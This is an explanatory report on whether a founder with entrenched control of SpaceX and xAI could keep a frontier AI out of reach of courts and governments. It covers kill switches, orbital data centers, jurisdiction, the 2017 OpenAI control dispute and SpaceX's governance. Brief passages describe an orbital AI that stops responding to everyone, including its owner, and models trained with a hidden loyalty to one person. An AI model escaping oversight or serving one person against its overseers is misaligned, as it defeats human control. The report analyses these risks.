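# One founder's control over a powerful AI system, and whether courts and governments could still shut it down

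## What it would mean for one person to control an AI beyond reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. People use the models to write software, do research and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The more of this work the models do, the more it matters who instructs them and who could stop them.

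Some AI policy researchers worry that one person whom nobody could remove might come to control a very capable AI system and keep it running where no court or government could shut it down. SpaceX is the obvious company to test this worry against because it has a founder with most of the shareholder votes, a frontier AI developer, its own rockets and a plan to put data centers in orbit. None of this is evidence of a plan to escape the law.

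### What a frontier model consists of, and what stops it

To train a model, a company runs an enormous quantity of text and other material through thousands of chips while a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs become useful. Those numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, which engineers call inference. The chips receive a request over a network, process it using the weights, and send out an answer or an action.

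Running an AI model therefore requires its weights, chips, electricity, a network link, and staff to repair, update and guard the system. This list has changed little in a decade. In January 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk in an email that the organization had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data center and the best software team (OpenAI, 2024).

"Shutting down" an AI can mean stopping the copies that are running now or making sure that nobody can start another, which is much harder. If the power goes off and the backup runs out, the model stops answering, but the weights remain on disk and the company can restart it when the power returns. Cutting the network link stops the system from acting on the outside world, but the chips can keep calculating. If the staff walk out, the model probably keeps running until something breaks. Deleting the weights prevents a restart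 only if nobody kept a copy.

When a model runs in a building on the ground, outsiders can reach most of what it needs to run. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, calls data centers "a rare anchor keeping machine intelligence within reach of public policy". An electricity company can turn off the substation, and police or soldiers can enter the building. A town or county can also use its hold over the site to bargain with the owner. Officials would seldom need to go that far, because they could first order the company to stop, and its own engineers would shut the model down. But a company obeys such an order partly because it knows officials could have the power cut or send people in. If they could do neither, the order would lose some of its force.

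### Control and reach are separate claims

Here, a person controls an AI system if they decide how to train it, who may use it and what instructions it gets, and nobody inside the company can overrule or replace them. Whether anyone outside the company could stop the system is a separate question, which depends mostly on the machines it runs on, where they are and what powers the police have. Evidence that one person controls the system is therefore not evidence that outsiders couldn't stop it, or vice versa.

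xAI's Colossus computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how far apart they can be. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed a federal lawsuit alleging that xAI had run 27 methane gas turbines there without authorization, according to Fudan University's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2026), a commentary from its AI governance center. Musk's hold on the company did nothing to keep the plant out of court. The opposite case is a model whose weights thousands of strangers have downloaded. No one person controls it, and no one can recall it either. Leicht describes another version, in which an AI system running on satellites stops responding to everyone on Earth, its owner included.

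The claims should also be kept apart because solving one problem can worsen the other. Leicht argues that governments should not let companies put large amounts of AI computing into orbit without a remote kill switch, a technical way, prepared in advance, to slow, suspend or stop the system. He also warns that detailed remote oversight would itself concentrate a great deal of power, and should not end up with an unconstrained executive. If a president alone held the switch, the system would be within reach again, but one person would still have final control over it, and perhaps over every rival system too.

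"Out of reach" can also mean several things, because lawyers divide a state's authority into the power to make rules, the power to decide cases and the power to enforce. A state's rules and judgments can cover people and things well beyond its border, but its power to enforce them, called enforcement jurisdiction, mostly ends there. Suppose a driver speeds in a foreign country. That country set the speed limit, and its court can impose a fine even after the driver has gone home. But its bailiffs cannot take the money from the driver's house unless the driver's own country agrees to help. If the driver owns a holiday flat in the country that imposed the fine, the bailiffs have something to seize, and the fine will probably get paid.

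When people call an AI system out of reach, they may mean any of these:

- No law applies to it, because no state has authority over the place or the machine.
- A law applies, and a court may even have ruled, but officials have no practical way to carry out the order. This is the driver without the flat.
- Officials could stop it, but only by destroying it, for instance with a missile.

A government that can stop an AI only with a missile still has an option, but not a moderate one. It will hesitate to destroy expensive machines, and perhaps damage other people's property, even when it has good grounds. A government that can cut the power for an afternoon can act on a suspicion, and restore the power if the suspicion was wrong.

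Writing on orbital data centers, which are groups of satellites that carry AI chips, often mixes these meanings. The Fudan University commentary suggests that unclear jurisdiction could help Musk keep his projects "beyond the reach of existing regulatory frameworks". But the same passage acknowledges that under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over its space objects, so orbit is not a place without law. (The commentary names the launching state, but the treaty gives jurisdiction to the state of registry, the country that has the object on its register.) The commentary also offers no evidence that Musk chose orbit for this reason. Leicht is more careful. He writes that American law would still cover an American company's satellites, but that officials would have no way to enforce it short of shooting them down. Otherwise they could only "hope the legal entity still cares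 about injunctions", which are court orders to do something or to stop.

A state that cannot reach an AI system may still be able to put heavy pressure on its owner. A company with satellites in orbit, for example, still has bank accounts, offices, launch pads and executives on the ground. Whether that pressure is enough depends on how much the owner stands to lose and whether the owner could still turn the system off.

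### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

The worry about control is older than the worry about reach, and much of its history is documented. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Altman, now its chief executive, had proposed to Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for compute, the chips and computing capacity that AI runs on, and that a for-profit company was the way to raise it. They spent about six weeks that summer arguing over who would hold the company's shares and board seats.

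Their emails came out through Musk's later lawsuit, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI published a large set of them, with some redactions, in December 2024. The emails deserve more weight than the headings between them, because OpenAI was the defendant and wrote those headings, one of which describes Musk as demanding "absolute control". OpenAI also chose which emails to print.

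Musk's proposal, in an email of September 13, 2017, is less blunt. His investment round would come with the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would have three seats. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or perhaps sixteen people. With four seats out of sixteen, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board turned out to be against them.

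Under the plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, two votes against would have been enough to block a candidate, and Musk would have had the right to appoint four of the seven. Read literally, the plan let his appointees block the new directors whose arrival would have reduced his control.

Sutskever and Brockman reached a similar conclusion in their reply of September 20, though they did not make that calculation. They wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that he might keep control anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary", and cited his insistence on being chief executive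 even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could build one that prevented this.

This argument is about structure and would apply to any founder, as the email shows. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, and that they shared his fear. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment in the negotiation, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They were not neutral either, and admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier.

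In the email, the two researchers disagreed with Musk, who had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was really on the way to AGI. If they were right, staff lose some of their power to refuse as the company gets closer to AGI, which is when that power is most needed.

Musk answered nine minutes later, "Discussions are over." He left the board in February 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Altman testified in May 2026 that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said something to the effect that perhaps he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was Musk's opponent in the lawsuit and was recalling a conversation from almost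 nine years earlier.

The lawsuit could have tested what a court will do about control of an AI company, but it was dismissed because Musk sued too late. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and its investor Microsoft could have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had missed the deadline to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's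 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The Fudan University commentary concludes from the outcome that courts will not necessarily enforce founders' informal agreements about a company's mission. That may well be true, but the ruling is weak evidence for it because it was about a deadline. No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a binding promise, and it is still unclear whether a judge would remove the leaders of a frontier AI company for breaking one.

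In the September 2017 exchange, the founders argued about who would head a company whose computers were on the ground in a country with courts. They did not discuss whether a government could switch the system off. Brockman had even written to Musk that July that the work would at some point become a government project, putting a question mark in place of the date.

### From the founder to the power supply

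A founder cannot run a frontier model alone. Turning the founder's wishes into a working system depends on a series of people and things, and somebody might refuse at each step.

| Link | What it covers | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | The person who gives the final orders | The founder, perhaps under threat of punishment by a court |
| Company | Board seats, votes and the company's charter | Directors, shareholders and judges who apply company law |
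| Staff | Engineers, operators and security teams | Employees whose work the founder cannot replace |
| Model | The weights and the behavior that training gave them | Developers who train it to refuse unlawful orders, and testers who look for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person |
| Machines | Data centers, satellites or other computers | Site owners, police and the state with authority over the place or object |
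| Supplies | Electricity, replacement chips, launches, network links and money | Utilities, chipmakers, launch regulators and lenders |

One refusal can be enough to stop the founder, but only if the founder has no way around it. A founder who can replace directors can overcome a director's objection, and an engineer's resignation matters less if an AI system can do the engineer's job. The links also depend on one another, because a founder who controls the company also chooses the staff who train the model. The overlap is wider than usual at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer and also builds and launches the satellites.

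Refusals also work at different speeds. Cutting the power to a data center takes effect almost at once. Refusing to launch replacement satellites would leave the ones already in orbit running until their chips wore out, so an order to stop launching would have to come years before the emergency it was meant to address.

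## Why the strongest AI may gather in a few firms

Twenty companies are unlikely to have equally capable models, because frontier training is so expensive and AI that does AI research might turn a small lead into a large one. If they did, one founder's control over one of the companies would matter much less, because customers could go elsewhere and a government that wanted that company's AI switched off could still use the other nineteen companies' models.

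### The cost of staying at the frontier

The computation used in a notable frontier training run has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). If that growth continued for five more years, a training run would use about 1,800 times as much computation as one does now.

Much of this cost is fixed, since a company pays for a training run once, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that such costs favor companies that can pay from their own funds or reserve scarce chips years ahead. Marciniak also describes a loop in which compute improves models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for the next data centers. The article reviews existing research and doesn't measure how strong this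 loop is.

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its spending commitments came to about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Few companies could get suppliers to sign contracts on that scale. But even at Anthropic, compute spending grew faster than revenue, rising 77% over the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%. Its customers can also leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

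Following the leading AI company closely is easier than matching it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year, so a company could match the leader's year-old model with about a third of the computation. It could also rent chips instead of building a data center. Reflection AI, a startup that develops models for anyone to download, rents chips from SpaceX, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). High costs therefore probably limit how many companies can be at the very front, but still allow a larger group to stay not far behind.

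### How a small lead could grow

That group might fall further behind if AI took over much of the work of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that worldwide research effort grows less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI contributed about as much as humans, total research effort would start to grow much faster. A company's best model would help build a better one, which would help more with the next. The company could do this with an unreleased model that its rivals couldn't use.

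If each improvement speeds up the next, the growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small initial lead then becomes proportionally larger over time, even if everyone is on the same growth curve.

Suppose two firms are on the same curve, one of them six months ahead, and a single number can measure how capable each firm's AI is. If growth is exponential, the follower's capability after *t* years might be 2^t, which doubles every year. The leader's is then 2^(t + 0.5), which is always 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much. If growth is faster than exponential, the follower's capability might instead be 2^(t²), which doubles in the first year, grows 8-fold in the second and 32-fold in the third. The leader's is then 2^((t + 0.5)²), which is 2^(t + 0.25) times the follower's, a ratio that doubles every year.

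| Years | Exponential: follower | Exponential: leader | Leader's multiple | Faster: follower | Faster: leader | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 16 | 76 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 512 | 4,871 | 9.5 |

In both cases the follower stays exactly six months behind, but more happens in those six months when growth is faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example about the size of economies, with a steeper curve and a longer head start. In one unit of time, the leader's economy goes from about 20 times as large as the follower's to about 150 times as large.

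MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a toy example, and they expect less explosive progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that nothing else runs short, but AI researchers might think of experiments much faster than the company's chips could run them. If growth dropped below exponential, the ratio between the leader and the follower would shrink. The example also assumes that the follower cannot catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or buying more chips. If the follower had cut the lag to three months by the third year, the leader would be about 3 times ahead instead of 9.5.

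The leader would also have to use its advantage before the follower caught up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up scarce minerals, chips and sites for power generation, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulation. Six months may be too short for many of these steps unless AI speeds them up too.

### Owning several layers

A company can also gain an advantage by owning several things AI depends on, such as data centers, models and apps. Marciniak notes that this can make a service cheaper and more coherent, but customers who have built their data and working habits around one company's products find it expensive to leave. When chips are scarce, a company that owns data centers can also put its own models first.

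Besides its rockets and orbital plans, SpaceX has the Starlink satellite internet network (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*). In February 2026 it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI had taken over the parent company of the social network X the year before, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX still depends on Nvidia for chips. Its own chip-making project, TeraFab, isn't expected to operate in any meaningful way for the next few years, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*.

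So far this hasn't put Grok in the lead. SpaceX rented out its Colossus 1 data center after network delays and mismatched chips made it hard to use alongside its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. eWeek reports that every co-founder of xAI except Musk has left. A company can evidently own the machines and still lack the engineering or the people to make the best model with them, but it can rent them to companies that do better.

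### Renting from a rival

Anthropic was the tenant at Colossus 1. According to SpaceX's SEC filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

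By October the deal had more than doubled. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's SEC filing, which puts the maximum at $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The monthly bill reaches about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Neither side can cancel one agreement until its initial period ends in January 2027, or the other until March 2027. After that, either side can cancel with 90 days' written notice.

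If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose part of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Replacing it might be hard. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers and partners either depends on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise money, or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. SpaceX, by contrast, told the SEC in June that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use it for its own models. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the agreement's short term.

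SpaceX also depends on one unnamed customer, which provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter, without naming the supplier. If all of it came from SpaceX, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, but less than half of its capacity, since Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more.

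Anthropic has other suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's draft filing, lists planned spending of $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and at least $160 billion on chips from Broadcom. Losing SpaceX would probably hurt Anthropic badly for some months but not put it out of business. SpaceX would lose its largest customer and might not find another tenant quickly. So far Musk has put money ahead of rivalry. He has publicly criticized Anthropic's chatbot Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts, but still rents Anthropic the chips. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite might well happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

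Google, which has a large cloud business of its own, also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Three competing developers, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, have now turned to one founder's company for computing power. Marciniak warns that customers can choose among several models without noticing that the models share a supplier. SpaceX could end Anthropic's lease and cut off the chips it rents, but that would not let SpaceX decide how Anthropic trains Claude or who may use it.

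### What a panel of experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries, in effect, how seriously they take the prospect of concentrated power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then may change their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

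The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

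The survey defined power centralization as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those who own or have access to powerful AI, so that benefits are shared unfairly and inequality grows. With no new precautions, the experts gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With precautions, they lowered that chance to 11%. They expected precautions to help more with reckless competition between AI developers, lowering the chance of catastrophic harm from 16.6% to 7%. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

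The 18% covers more than the chance that one person will take control. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a lasting authoritarian regime, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert who thought rule by one founder impossible could still have given a high figure because of inequality.

The figure itself may also be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of risk specialists, who often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The panel disagreed especially widely about risks with no historical record, such as this one. The study is decent evidence that many specialists rank concentrated power among the most serious AI risks, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

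### How close the followers are

No company is alone at the frontier of AI. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and describes a much more crowded field of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It says the open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

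The best open models are not far behind, though. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capability index. The average score gap was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the estimated lag depends on which closed models count as equals. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, matched the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with some closed models five months older and others eight or nine months older.

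These comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading labs have built but not released. If a company began to pull ahead by using its best model for its own research, public rankings might not show it for some time. Measuring the lead in months can also hide a growing gap. In the table above, the follower is six months behind in every row, but under faster-than-exponential growth the leader goes from 1.2 times ahead to 9.5 times ahead.

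Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A company that can run a million copies of a model is more powerful than one that can run only a thousand copies of an equally good model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

### A few firms or one

High costs and ownership of several layers of the AI supply chain explain why there might be four such companies instead of forty, but not why there would be only one. The market is big enough to support several, and large suppliers and customers have reason to keep more than one in business. Getting down to one would probably take a series of mergers, a cloud provider that cut off rival AI companies at a critical moment, or a lead that grew as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. The growing lead is the hardest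 to rule out, because it could begin inside a company before outsiders noticed.

A founder would find it much harder to defy a court if four companies had the strongest AI than if only one did. With four, engineers who refused to go along could find similar work elsewhere, and customers could switch to another model. The government could also use the other companies' AI to defend its networks and work out what the founder's company was doing. If the founder's company were the only one, the government might need that company's AI to act against it.

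## How company law can make a founder impossible to remove

Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive without permission from a court or government, so they are among the first people who could stop a founder. SpaceX's directors, however, cannot dismiss Elon Musk.

### How a board removes a chief executive

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. To dismiss the chief executive, a director calls a board meeting with whatever notice the bylaws require. If enough directors attend and most of those present vote for dismissal, the chief executive loses the job at once. The directors don't have to prove wrongdoing, although the company may owe severance. They then name a successor and tell the banks and the staff who is in charge.

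If the directors won't act, shareholders can vote them out and elect others who will. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, for example over company money spent on the chief executive's private projects. Any damages go to the company.

A founder with most of the votes can defeat much of this by replacing directors who cause trouble. Even so, boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive, as governance experts point out in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. That authority could matter in an emergency, because directors who discovered a crime could dismiss the founder the same day, before the founder had time to replace them.

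### What SpaceX changed

SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Under its dual-class structure, Class A shares, which anyone can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. In its preliminary prospectus of June 3, SpaceX listed Musk as the holder of 93.6% of Class B, counting shares he could get by exercising options.

Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the other four, but Musk has most of those votes too. He can remove any other director without giving a reason. He can do this through a written consent signed by holders of enough votes, without calling a meeting or giving notice, so he could remove directors who planned to defy him before they met.

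Even directors who stayed in office could not dismiss Musk. Under the charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, so in practice he would have to vote for his own removal. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters that this provision is "not common", according to *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), an unsigned blog post.

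A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, but it keeps its ten votes if Musk passes it to a family member or certain trusts. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The charter would therefore let Musk leave control of SpaceX to his children. Altman testified that Musk had once talked of doing this with OpenAI.

SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder has more than half the votes. The stock exchange therefore does not require it to have a majority of independent directors, or to leave pay and board nominations to independent directors alone. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Its audit committee reviews deals between the company and its insiders, and members cannot vote on deals in which they have an interest. The investor Roelof Botha joined the board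 and this committee as an independent director in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Musk ran PayPal before Botha became its finance chief, and he has the votes to remove Botha from SpaceX's board.

### Going to court against the founder

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the company, for shareholders who want to bring derivative suits, which are suits on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the full 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. In the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and the investment firms of Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, hold that much. Pension funds could pool their shares to reach 3%, but they would have to find one another and agree first. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at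 another Texas company, though SpaceX acknowledged there could be further challenges.

Shareholders who got that far would have to prove that a director or officer had breached a duty, and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A reckless decision made in good faith would probably not be enough.

Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* lists mandatory arbitration among the provisions that preserve Musk's authority, but arbitration is only a fallback. Shareholders must first take their disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. A case goes to arbitration in Houston only if another court has refused, in a final decision, to transfer it to the Business Court. If the arbitration clause then turns out to be unenforceable, the case goes to a federal court in Houston.

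Shareholders also give up jury trials. They can't bring class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together, unless SpaceX agrees. Few small investors would pay for their own lawsuit to recover a few hundred dollars. SpaceX maintains that even claims under the main federal law on securities trading belong in the Texas court, although that law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over them. The company admits that nobody has tested this position.

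Shareholders face a similar obstacle if they want to put a proposal to a vote instead of suing. They must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 20% of the votes, so they would have to ask Musk.

The charter also leaves Musk free to own businesses that compete with SpaceX and to take certain business opportunities elsewhere. He could, for instance, start another AI company without first offering the project to SpaceX. Even if a board gained control of SpaceX, the work it wanted to stop might already have moved to another company.

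### How many votes Musk has

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes differ because they describe different dates and count different shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (April 2026) put it at roughly 79%, with about 42% of the equity. The June prospectus has two figures for his share of the votes just after the share sale. The 82.4% on the cover matches the number of shares that existed on March 31 and leaves out Musk's options. The 84.4% in the ownership table starts from the shares that existed on May 1 and includes options on 350 million Class B shares.

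Reports on an ownership notice that Musk filed in August differ in the same way. trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026) reports that he holds 48.4% of the shares and more than 82% of the votes. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026), which describes his holdings at the end of June, reports the same percentage of shares but over 85% of the votes.

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter gives the most recent share count. On October 15 there were about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares, which together carried 61.6 billion votes. If Musk still held the shares listed in the prospectus (0.85 billion Class A and 5.22 billion Class B), he had 53.0 billion votes, or about 86% of the total, not counting his options.

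Musk's share of the votes has probably grown since SpaceX went public, even though the company issued new shares to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, for $60 billion. The number of Class B shares fell by about 268 million between May and October. If other holders sold or converted those shares, each went from ten votes to one, which increased Musk's share of the total.

SpaceX issued Musk 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he keeps only if the company meets performance and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, and they account for about 13 billion of his votes.

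The founder could hold a majority of the votes with far fewer shares than he has. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *b* of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is 10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*), which is more than half when *b* is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. With 20% of the company, the founder would have about 71% of the votes.

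Other people hold some of SpaceX's Class B shares, so Musk would need slightly more than 9.1%. On the October figures, he could sell all his Class A shares and about three-quarters of his Class B shares, and still have a majority of all votes with 9.8% of the company. (He can't do this yet. He agreed not to sell for about a year after the offering, and some of his shares are the restricted ones.)

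Even a holder with fewer votes than that could be safe from removal, because only Class B votes count in that decision. Other people appear to hold about 115 million Class B shares. If Musk kept slightly more than that, he would own less than 1% of SpaceX but could still choose most of its directors and block his own dismissal, even though other shareholders could outvote him on ordinary matters. SpaceX has said the separate election continues for as long as any Class B share exists.

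Musk may soon give up some of his votes, because SpaceX is discussing a merger with Tesla, the carmaker he also runs. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he could have about 56% of the votes in the combined company. The terms were still unsettled in early December, and holders of more than half of Tesla's shares would have to approve the merger, according to *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026). Musk had just under 20% of Tesla's shares in June, so Tesla's other shareholders could block the merger, but SpaceX's other shareholders have too few votes to do so.

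### Who can remove the heads of other AI companies

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is the nearest parallel. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, also through Class B shares that carry ten votes each. He can replace Meta's directors, but they could in principle dismiss him first. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Musk has gone much further than earlier founders. She says he is taking away the three strongest powers shareholders have over a chief executive, starting with the vote (*Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*).

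Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust special votes, designed to let trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the board over time. Directors chosen this way could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. But as Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its public offering creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. It also names as a model The New York Times, where one family has long elected most of the directors through a separate class of shares.

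Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. Sam Altman therefore has no votes to protect him from removal. But nearly the same people sat on both boards after the restructuring, so the foundation would have been checking decisions its own board members had made.

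### Two chief executives who came back

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors then on OpenAI's board voted Altman out, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He owned no shares in the company, and nothing in its charter protected him.

Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

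Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia, owns only a few percent of its shares, and they carry no extra votes. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on November 23. NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* that the board cited input from the US government when it said his return posed no national security risk. Because Huang resigned, the episode doesn't show whether the board would have dismissed him.

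Even a founder without special voting rights can evidently be hard to replace if the staff, investors or government want that person in charge. But Altman and Huang needed other people to take them back, and those people could have refused or set conditions. By contrast, if Musk resigned from SpaceX, he could elect a board that would reappoint him.

### Starlink in Ukraine

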